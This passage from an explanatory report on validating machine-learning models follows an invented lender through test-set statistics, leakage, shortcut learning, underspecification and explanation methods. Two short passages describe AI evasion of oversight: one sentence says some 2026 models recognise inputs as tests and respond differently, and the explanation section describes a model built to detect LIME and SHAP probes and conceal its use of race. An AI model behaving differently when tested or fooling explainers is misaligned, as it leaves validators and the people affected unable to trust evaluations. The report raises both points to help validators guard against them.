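| 200,000 | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

### Small groups

Suppose 300 of the held-out loans went to farms, and the network got 36 of them wrong. That error rate is also 12%, but Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate for farms between 4% and 20%. The binomial calculation narrows this to roughly 8.5% to 16%. A network that is much less accurate for farms than for other businesses could easily produce this result.

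The more groups a validator checks, the more likely it is that at least one result will be misleading. With 20 groups and a separate 95% interval for each, about one interval in 20 may miss the true value. To be 95% confident in all 20 at once, the validator has to divide the 5% risk of error among them, which widens the margin for a group of 300 to 10.6 points.

The lender needs about 2,050 farm loans in the test set to reduce the margin for farms to three points. A random test set with the same share of farms would need nearly 137,000 loans to contain that many. The lender could instead deliberately hold out a larger share of farm loans and give them less weight in the overall error rate. But if farms make up the same share of all 220,000 records, the lender has only about 3,300 farm loans, and holding out 2,050 would leave 1,250 for training. For small groups, then, the lender may not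 have enough records both to train the network well and to measure how well it works.

### One test set and many models

Developers rarely build a single model. If the lender's team trains 1,000 networks and reports the one with the lowest error on the test set, that network probably had some luck. The remedy is the same union bound that classical theory applies to training, but with 1,000 models in place of 2^32,000,000:

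t = √(ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) / 2n) ≈ 0.016

The margin rises from about one point to 1.6. Even with a million networks, it would be only 2.1 points.

That calculation assumes that the developers listed all 1,000 networks before seeing any test results. In practice, they try a network and use its score to design the next one, so the number of networks they could have ended up with is much larger. Suppose they learn only whether each new network beat the previous best. After 100 rounds of yes-or-no answers, they could have followed any of about 2^100 paths, and the margin widens to 4.3 points. If they see the exact score each time, or read the individual mistakes, they learn more per round and the guarantee weakens faster.

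A validator therefore needs to know how often the developers used the test set and what they saw.

### Two rebuilt benchmarks

Image researchers have done the opposite of what the theorem asks, tuning models on the same public test sets for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked how much harm this had done. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 2,000 and 10,000 pictures, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. They drew pictures from the same sources and gave the people who labelled them the same instructions. Then they tested models from a decade of research:

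| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy on the original test | Accuracy on the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model tested | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| VGG, a widely used design | CIFAR-10 | 93.0% | 84.9% |
| Best model tested | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| AlexNet, from 2012 | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Chance can't explain drops this large, since the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is at most one point. The results also count against the obvious explanation, reuse of the old tests. If later developers had mostly been learning the quirks of the old pictures, their improvements should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

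Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. For ImageNet, they had asked at least ten paid workers whether each picture showed a given object, and they used the answers to build three test sets from one pool of correctly labelled pictures. On the set where an average of 73% of workers said the picture showed the object, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. It was 3.2 points lower on the set that averaged 85%, and 2.1 points higher on the set that averaged 93%.

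Part of the drop came from how the replication chose its pictures. The team matched new pictures to old ones by worker approval. Each picture had so few workers that this measure was noisy, and some of the chosen pictures were harder than their scores suggested. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured approval again and corrected for this bias, which left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

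The result on test-set reuse is reassuring but limited. Recht and colleagues point out that reuse might have inflated every model's score on the old test by about the same amount, which their method can't detect. They also don't know why reuse did so little harm. Researchers may in effect have accepted only clear improvements, or the models may have been too similar for anyone to find one that suited the old test by luck. Neither explanation is certain to apply to a lender with its own data and a determined development team.

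Accuracy was also sensitive to details of data collection, which is more worrying for the lender. Suppose its test counts a loan as a default once payments are 90 days overdue, but the branch that will use the network waits until 120. That difference could change the error rate by more than the one-point margin, and no calculation based on the 20,000 loans would reveal it.

### Leakage and contamination

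A test set can also fail because of leakage, which happens when information about the answers reaches the model. The lender's records might include the date its collections team last contacted the borrower. That field would almost give away a default, but it would be blank for a new applicant. Or one business owner might have a loan in the training data and another in the test set, so the network could score well by recognising the owner.

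The arithmetic still works in these cases, but it estimates the error rate for applicants whose future the lender partly knows, which is not the rate the lender needs. More test cases would make this estimate more precise without fixing the problem.

Leakage is common even among researchers. In their 2023 survey, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression. A validator who sees a deep network beat a regression by a wide margin should therefore check for leakage before trusting the result. *MLEAP Final Report*, written for EASA by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, also lists poor data splits among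 the common mistakes in practice.

To find leakage, the validator can ask when the lender first knew each input and remove any recorded after the loan decision. Putting all of an owner's loans on the same side of the split keeps repeat borrowers from appearing in both the training and test data. An input that predicts default almost perfectly on its own is also suspect.

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet and may not know what it contains. It can include the questions and answers of public tests, a problem researchers call contamination. Deleting exact copies doesn't solve it, because paraphrases and translations remain. In 2024, a team at Scale AI wrote new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school problems. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well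 on both sets, so each model has to be checked for contamination separately.

If the lender used a language model to assess applications, the SBA's loan records would make a poor test because the outcomes may be in the model's training data. The records are public, and statistics students have worked on them for years. The lender's own unpublished files would be safer. Even a secret test may not show how some 2026 models behave in use, because they often identify inputs as possible tests and may respond differently to them.

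### Failures too rare to find

Some mistakes matter far more than the average one. Suppose the lender's worst fear is that the network will approve an obvious fraud for the maximum amount, and this never happens in the 20,000 test loans. If the true rate of such failures is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately:

p ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures in n test cases, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a lender whose model approves no frauds in 20,000 test cases, the limit is 1.5 in 10,000, whereas Hoeffding's inequality would only put the rate below about 87 in 10,000. But at 1.5 in 10,000, a lender with 100,000 applications a year could still approve 15 frauds. One failure in the test would raise the limit to about 4.7/n.

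The rule is discouraging for anything that must almost never fail. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take more than 1.1 million years on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years, but budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. By the rule of three, showing that the system met the target would take 30 billion hours without a failure.

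Butler and Finelli also showed that fixing each bug as it is found and extrapolating from the improvement would take too long. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs, and just finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Extrapolation is even riskier for a neural network, since retraining it to fix one mistake can change its answers on other inputs.

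Another idea is to have three teams write separate programs and let the programs vote. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in several billion hours. But if they failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. We have little reason to expect better from networks trained on the same loans. Recht and colleagues found that many of their image networks made the same mistakes on CIFAR-10.

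Butler and Finelli found an exception. A system that receives one input a month, but can be tested on one every tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. A loan network can score applications fast enough for this kind of test, but the tester must also know the right answers, and it can take years to learn whether a loan was a good one.

#### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to road deaths and driverless cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars did no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

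That figure assumes no deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet, and involve about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went on sale.

That mileage is now achievable. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo (2026) analysed the 220 million miles to March 2026 and reported an estimated 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places, a 94% reduction. Those figures imply about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. Even allowing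 for chance in such a small number, the reduction is probably between 82% and 99%. Statistical testing can therefore establish a large improvement in a rare outcome from only a few events.

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in RAND's test for deaths, but they don't show that Waymo has passed it. The test requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo's main comparison counts fatal and serious injuries together. RAND's rate also covers all American roads, whereas Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' warning that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

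Waymo collected most of this evidence by carrying passengers, after deciding by other means that the cars were safe enough to release. It also changed the software during that period. Hoeffding's inequality and the rule of three apply to a fixed model, but Waymo generally pools all its driverless miles because dividing them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. It evaluates each new version separately before release. A lender that retrains its network every quarter would also have to choose between a small amount of evidence about the current network and a large amount about earlier versions.

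#### Prior knowledge

Test results can support a stronger claim if the assessor already has good reason to trust the system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) develops this idea for driverless cars, using a cautious form of Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. It finds that prior knowledge can help substantially if a car's design justifies a strong expectation of safety before road tests begin.

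Suppose an assessor thinks the lender's network either never approves an obvious fraud or does so once in 10,000 cases. If the assessor starts out 90% sure that it never does, 20,000 cases without such an approval reduce the probability of the 1-in-10,000 error rate from 10% to 1.5%. If the assessor starts out only 50% sure, the same test result reduces that probability from 50% to 12%.

The lack of a theory weakens the test here. Physics can justify a starting belief of 90% for a steel cable, but a validator has much less to justify such a belief for a deep network, and so has to do more testing to reach the same conclusion. Assuming 90% anyway would give a better result without any better evidence.

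### The order of work

The guarantee holds only if the validator works in the right order, first defining the purpose and the measure of success. An error rate of 12% could mean that the lender's network approves 2,000 of the 4,000 borrowers who will default and refuses 400 good ones, or that it approves 400 who will default and refuses 2,000 good ones. A bank would probably judge these networks very differently. Salako and Muhammad show that logging failures without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use the log cautiously. The validator should count the two kinds of error separately and decide what result would be acceptable before seeing any. Galibert and colleagues warn that standard accuracy measures capture only technical performance, so an aircraft maker has to connect them to what the whole system needs. If accuracy is 95%, it also has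 to ask how the errors in the other 5% of cases are distributed.

The validator, not the developers, should choose the held-out loans, remove any inputs the lender could not have known when it made them, and hide the outcomes from the developers. The developers should use a separate set of loans to compare candidate networks.

The smallest group that matters should determine the size of the test. If the lender has too few farm loans for the margin of error it wants, it can accept a wider margin or exclude farm loans from the network's approved use.

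The developers then hand over one finished network, and the validator tests it once. If the network fails and the developers change it, the old test loans have influenced the new version. The lender can set aside fresh loans for the next test, or reuse the old ones and widen the margin to allow for that.

Finally, the validator reports intervals and says who they cover. The entry for the lender's network might read: "For borrowers like those we approved in the past, the error rate is between 11% and 13%, with 95% confidence. For farms, it is between 4% and 20%. We have not measured it for applicants we would previously have refused." A network that relies on different patterns in the data could have the same entry.

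## Checking whether the model relies on the wrong patterns

The lender's network might achieve its 12% error rate partly by recognising which branch sent the application. The branch would then be a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the available data but not in the conditions that matter. An ordinary held-out test can't expose a shortcut, because the held-out cases come from the same records and contain the same pattern.

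Shortcuts often come from a judgement someone has already made. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions a network for diagnosing skin conditions that relied heavily on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink was a good predictor in the training photographs because a doctor had already decided that those spots looked cancerous. It would be missing when the network was used to help a doctor make that decision. Similarly, a lender's records might show requests for extra collateral that loan officers made only when they already had doubts.

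### Networks that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested the networks on new X-rays from both and on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

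A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and NIH, had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The 0.931 overstated how well the network detected pneumonia, because it scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. About 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, scored 0.861.

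A network can apply that rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do this, and it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two hospitals. The metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped the network, but cropping it out would not have prevented this, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

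That still doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital. To find out, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system, in which 5% of patients always had pneumonia overall. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from the same two | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
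| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital predicted the diagnosis more strongly, the network did better on the familiar hospitals and worse in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, but the gap in the last row is far too large to be due to chance.

During the pandemic, many research teams made a similar mistake. They took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so a network could identify the patients from any trace of the source. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks trained on such data relied on these traces, including text printed on the images, and did much worse at new hospitals. They also warned that testing at a new hospital may not reveal every shortcut, because some work there too. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube,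 and a network may learn to look for the tube. Zech and colleagues point out that it could then miss patients who arrive at the emergency department with a collapsed lung and no tube.

Performance can also drop over time at the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) studied a COVID-19 network that scored 0.76 on the data used to develop it and 0.67 on data from the same institution 11 months later. The network may have used a shortcut, but the patients and the virus may also have changed. Either way, the lender has a reason to test on later loans as well as loans from elsewhere.

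### Networks that tie on the test and differ in use

In the pneumonia study, relying on which hospital an X-ray came from raised the network's test score, so training favored that pattern. D'Amour and colleagues describe a different problem, which they call underspecification. The training data may not distinguish a good pattern from a bad one, so networks that rely on different patterns can get equal test scores. Chance factors, such as the random starting weights, then determine which network the developers get.

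Even in a model with two parameters, different parameter values can fit the same data equally well but give very different predictions. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. The rate is 0.2 when β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also when β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both versions fit the early case counts equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 5%.

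D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in deep networks by training each design several times, usually changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to expose a particular weakness.

- They trained 50 image networks that classified 75.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.
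- They trained 100 versions of a language model to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them were right in 96.0% to 96.5% of cases. But the correlation between a network's preference for "she" in an occupation and the share of women who work in it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.
- Ten networks for diabetic eye disease varied more on pictures from a type of camera that was missing from the training data than on the ordinary test.

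In the case closest to lending, a team used the hospital records of 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury. When staff order blood tests, and which ones they choose, can reveal how worried they are, which may improve predictions in one hospital and worsen them in another. The team trained 15 networks, using three designs with five seeds each, and all got similar scores. When the team shifted the times in the test records and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant, the scores fell and varied more. Two networks that differed only in their seed changed their decisions mostly at different points in patients' records. A network trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so that shortcut wasn't necessary.

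Retraining can therefore help a validator work out what is wrong. If a bad pattern raises the test score, all the retrained networks should learn it and fail in much the same way. The developers then need different data or must accept a lower test score. If some networks fail much more than others, the data did not determine which pattern they learned, and the developers may be able to rule out the bad pattern without lowering the test score much.

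Some of this evidence is weak. In a study of skin photographs, the variation between networks was hard to attribute to chance for only one skin type, and the team called the result exploratory. More importantly for a validator, scores on one stress test were usually poor predictors of scores on another, so a model that passes a test with pixelated images still needs to be tested with a new camera.

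These networks date from 2020 or earlier, and current image or language models may have different error rates. But the lender would train its small network from scratch on one company's records, much as these researchers did, so the same problems could easily arise.

### Whether a network that plans routes has a map

More recently, researchers have tested whether a network that predicts well has learned the structure behind its data, which they call a world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). The directions listed each ride's start, destination and turns, but included no map. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time, and nearly every turn it proposed was legal.

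A network's legal turns are weak evidence that it has learned a map. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without any information about the board. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested for consistency. If two routes reach the same corner with the same destination ahead, the same continuations are possible after both. On a scale from 0 to 1 for treating such routes alike, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

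When the researchers forced detours by replacing 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. The random-wandering network still produced 74% valid routes when they replaced three-quarters of its turns. But the map they drew from its routes contained streets that could not exist, and they concluded that this network was also far from having learned Manhattan's street layout.

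Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers*, based on their examination of the random-wandering network's internals. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the network's internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited those numbers to place the taxi at another corner, the network usually chose the correct turn for that corner. They found that the network had a good map but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position, especially late in a long ride with the destination still far away, which hardly ever happened in training. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

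The argument is convincing for that network, but it doesn't extend to the others. In the network trained on shortest routes, the position could be read that reliably for only 12.7% of intersections. The training data made the biggest difference, since random wandering covers streets and situations that efficient routes avoid. A lender's records have gaps like those in the shortest routes, because they contain only applicants whom loan officers approved.

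The failure on detours counts in an approval decision whichever team is right about its cause, but developers need to know the cause to choose a repair. Training on longer rides might fix a network that loses track of its position, but one without a map needs entirely different data.

### Whether a network that predicts orbits has a law

Kepler predicted the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to them. Newton later found the law of force that explains the ellipses and also applies to problems that Kepler's method can't handle. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network resembles Kepler's method or Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

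They then trained it a little further, this time to predict the force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

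A similar test on the board game Othello gave a clue to what networks learn instead. Researchers took a network trained to predict moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. Its reconstructions were often wrong but still had the same legal next moves as the real board. The network had learned enough of the board to predict moves.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure on orbits to the network's design. The earlier team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own initially random code, so the network had to learn from data which bins were next to each other, and did so only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's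 force. A network can therefore predict orbits accurately in at least two ways, and the length of its input can determine which one it learns.

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that adapting a network in order to examine it can corrupt the physics it had learned. The strange formulas might therefore partly reflect the extra training done for the test.

### Larger models

Vafa and his co-authors also tried simpler versions of their tests on general language models. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement. But it scored 0.21 for consistency, because it often allowed different continuations after two equivalent sets of clues. In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received planets' positions from five solar systems and the true force at 10 of the 450 points in each. The models weren't told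 that the numbers were forces. Most of their estimates for the other points were poor.

All of these models could state Newton's law if asked, so the orbit trial tested whether they would recognise from a few numbers that it applied. The models are also well behind those of late 2026. The results show that a model can do well on one task and still be inconsistent on a closely related one, but not how often this happens in a current model. A bank has to test the specific model it plans to use on the intended task.

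Most of these tests also need a known right answer, such as a street map or a law of physics, and nobody has one for small-business lending. The consistency test is easier to apply here. If a language model reads applicants' accounts, the validator can present the same accounts in two layouts and check whether the model extracts the same figures.

Comparing retrained versions is harder with a large model because a bank can afford to repeat only the last stage of training, in which developers adapt a general model to a task. Repeating only that stage probably understates how much retrained versions vary. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of the language model BERT from scratch and adapted each one 20 times. Networks adapted from the same copy tended to rely on gender to a similar degree on the pronoun task, but that degree varied between copies.

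### The lender's list of wrong patterns

For the invented lender, the validator should first list the patterns that the network could use but shouldn't. Loan officers and the people who maintain the records should help write the list, since they know how each field was filled in. Each pattern then needs a test in which it is no longer correlated with the outcome.

| Pattern | Why it might predict default in the old records | Test |
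|---|---|---|
| Branch code | Some branches handled most of the struggling businesses | Change only the code, and test on loans from other branches |
| Loan term of 20 years | Only loans backed by property ran that long | Score long loans that have no property behind them |
| Request for extra collateral | Officers asked for it when they already had doubts | Leave the field blank, as it would be on a new application |
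| Version of the application form | The lender changed the form just before a recession | Compare loans on both forms from the same months |

A pattern doesn't belong on the list just because nobody can explain it. Sudjianto and Zhang give the example of a customer's location, which may correlate with default but have no causal effect once the lender accounts for income and credit history. The lender's validator can compare default rates across branches for borrowers with similar incomes and credit histories. If the differences disappear, there is no good reason for the network to use the branch. If they remain, there may be a real local cause, and the lender has to judge whether it will last.

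The easiest test on the list is a sensitivity test that changes only one input of a real application, such as the branch code. Researchers call the altered application a counterfactual input. The test works well for a code that could have been different, but badly for inputs that depend on each other. For example, an applicant with high sales and no customers doesn't exist, so the network's answer for such an applicant means little.

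### Five versions of the lender's network

Suppose the lender has just bought a smaller one in another region and has the outcomes of 2,000 of the smaller lender's loans, 20% of which defaulted. The developers train the network five times with different seeds, and the validator scores both sets of loans with each version. The validator then rescores the new region's loans after replacing every branch code with that of an average branch. All the numbers are invented.

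| Network | Error on 20,000 held-out loans | Error in the new region | Error in the new region with a neutral branch code | Decisions in the new region that change with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 14% | 13.5% | 1% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 23% | 14.5% | 11% |
| 3 | 12.1% | 17% | 14% | 4% |
| 4 | 12.2% | 19% | 14% | 7% |
| 5 | 12.0% | 15% | 13.5% | 2% |

The margin of error for 2,000 loans is less than two percentage points, so chance can't explain a range from 14% to 23%. The last two columns suggest that the branch code is the cause. In the old records, struggling businesses had weak cash flow and also tended to come from certain branches. A network could use either pattern to identify them, and each version relied on a different mix of the two. The smaller lender had also numbered its branches from 1, so the networks scored its customers using the history of unrelated branches.

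Network 2 has the lowest error on the held-out loans, so a developer who chose by that score would have picked the version that does worst in the new region. Network 2 is wrong 23% of the time there, while predicting that every borrower will repay would be wrong 20% of the time.

Five versions may not be enough to find a problem like this. If a fraction q of training runs produce a bad network, the chance that none of n runs produces one is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 20%, that chance is 33% for five runs, and the developers would need 14 runs to bring it below 5%, which is practical for such a small network.

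The obvious fix is to remove the branch code and retrain. Suppose the five new networks have errors of 12.1% to 12.3% on the held-out loans and 13.5% to 14.5% in the new region. The lender has then lost almost no accuracy by removing the code. Averaging the five original networks would be less reliable, because D'Amour and colleagues warn that an average may do worse on stress tests than a carefully chosen version.

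Other inputs might still reveal the branch, just as most parts of an X-ray revealed the hospital. The validator can check by training a small model to guess the branch from the remaining inputs. If the small model succeeds, the shortcut is still available to the network, though the network may not be using it. Postcodes and loan officers' names would be the first fields to examine. The final test also needs fresh loans from the new region.

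### Results that should stop approval

As with the held-out test, the validator should set the limits in advance. The right numbers depend on what mistakes cost the lender, but any of these results would be a good reason to refuse approval:

- In a region or group where the lender plans to use the network, the upper end of the interval for its error is above the agreed limit, say 16%.
- The network does no better there than the bank's logistic regression.
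- A change that should make no difference, such as a new branch code, alters more than 1% of decisions.
- Retrained versions differ by more than chance on a test that matters, and nobody has found out why.

Networks 2, 3 and 4 fail the first test, and network 5 fails it narrowly, since its interval reaches about 16.6%. Network 1 passes the first and third tests. The other networks' failures matter even if the lender uses only network 1, because the same training process produced network 2, and the lender might get another like it the next time it retrains. A stress test measures only one trained network, so these failures don't show that network 1 is flawed, but it may have a different weakness that no test has found. Since removing the branch code does so little harm here, the validator should insist on it. If no repair were available, the validator could approve network 1 alone and require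 the full set of tests after every retraining.

### Patterns that nobody thought to list

The lender found its problem because somebody suspected the branch code, but one of the problems Zech and colleagues found was harder to spot. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a model could also have used the department as a shortcut for predicting it. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's system stored the emergency department's images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. A validator who had listed the hospital as a possible shortcut, but not the scanner, would have missed it.

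Methods that highlight the inputs behind a prediction can suggest patterns to add to the list. The theoretical result that networks tend to learn strong patterns first can also suggest some, since it gives the validator a reason to start with the strongest suspicious correlations in the records. But nobody can yet work out from a set of loan records and a training method which patterns the network will use. With a theory that predicted this, the validator could derive the list. For now, the list contains only patterns that the loan officers, developers and validator think of.

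## Explaining outputs, looking inside the network, or choosing a simpler model

To find out what drives a network's outputs without first guessing the patterns, the lender's validator could use a method that divides each output among the inputs (a post-hoc explanation), study the network's internal calculations (mechanistic interpretability), or persuade the lender to use a model that people can read.

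### How Shapley values and LIME work

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. When his method is applied to a model, the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score, called the baseline. The method starts from the baseline's inputs, switches them to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. The changes depend on the order of the switches, so the method averages each input's changes over every possible order.

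Take the model f = x₁ × x₂ and an applicant with inputs (2, 3), whose score is 6. From a baseline of (0, 0), switching x₁ first changes nothing, and switching x₂ then adds 6. In the other order, x₁ adds the 6. Each input therefore gets an average of 3. Other baselines give other answers:

| Baseline | Score at baseline | x₁ switched first | x₂ switched first | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
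|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | x₁ adds 0, then x₂ adds 6 | x₂ adds 0, then x₁ adds 6 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | x₁ adds 1, then x₂ adds 4 | x₂ adds 2, then x₁ adds 3 | 2 | 3 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | x₁ takes away 1, then x₂ adds 4 | x₂ adds 6, then x₁ takes away 3 | −2 | 5 |

In every row, the two values add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline's. But x₁ contributes as much as x₂ in the first row, contributes less in the second, and lowers the score in the third. The model doesn't determine which baseline is right. FinRegLab's *AI FAQS*, guides from a nonprofit that studies technology in lending, warn that the choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of method.

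Calculating exact Shapley values for a model with 30 inputs requires the model's score for more than a billion combinations of inputs, so most people use SHAP, a software library that estimates the values. Many of those combinations mix one applicant's sales with another's customer numbers, so the explanation depends partly on how the model scores businesses that could not exist.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains the network's score for a single application. It scores many slightly altered copies of the application with the network and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. Around (2, 3), the formula for f = x₁ × x₂ is about 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6, so LIME ranks x₁ first, while Shapley values with a baseline of (1, 1) rank x₂ first. Both rankings are correct, because LIME estimates the effect of a small change and Shapley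 values divide up the difference in output from the baseline. A LIME user also has to decide how close a copy must be to count, and a new random set of copies can change the explanation.

### Tests of the explanations themselves

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image network's output. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that reflects what the network learned should then change completely. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the upper layers became random. They mostly traced the edges in the picture, as an edge detector does without any network. Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld replied in 2021 that the outcome depends partly on the images and the task, so one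 failed check doesn't show that a method is unreliable everywhere.

The lender's validator can run the same check in an afternoon. If the explanations for declined applicants barely change when the developers scramble the network's weights, those explanations reflect the application forms rather than what the network learned.

Explanation methods that pass the check can still contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues called this the "disagreement problem" in 2022. They compared six methods on several datasets and found that the methods often differed on which inputs mattered most. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had encountered the problem at work, and people commonly resolved it with rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best.

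A developer can also design a model so that these methods give misleading explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can detect the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. Their model used race to make decisions about real people and switched to a harmless rule for the artificial inputs, so the explanations often pointed to an irrelevant input. The lender's own developers have no reason to do this, but a validator who can examine a vendor's model only through such explanations should know that it is possible.

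A 2024 proof by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues is more troubling for honest users. It shows that for most realistic networks, methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions about a model's behaviour. For example, suppose a network puts the risk of default at 5% for a business with sales of $1 million and at 15% for an applicant with sales of $400,000. If everything else is equal, sales get a Shapley value of 10 percentage points. That value is the same whether another $10,000 of sales would lower the applicant's risk or, because of a bump in the curve, raise it. To find out, the validator has to change the sales figure and run the network again.

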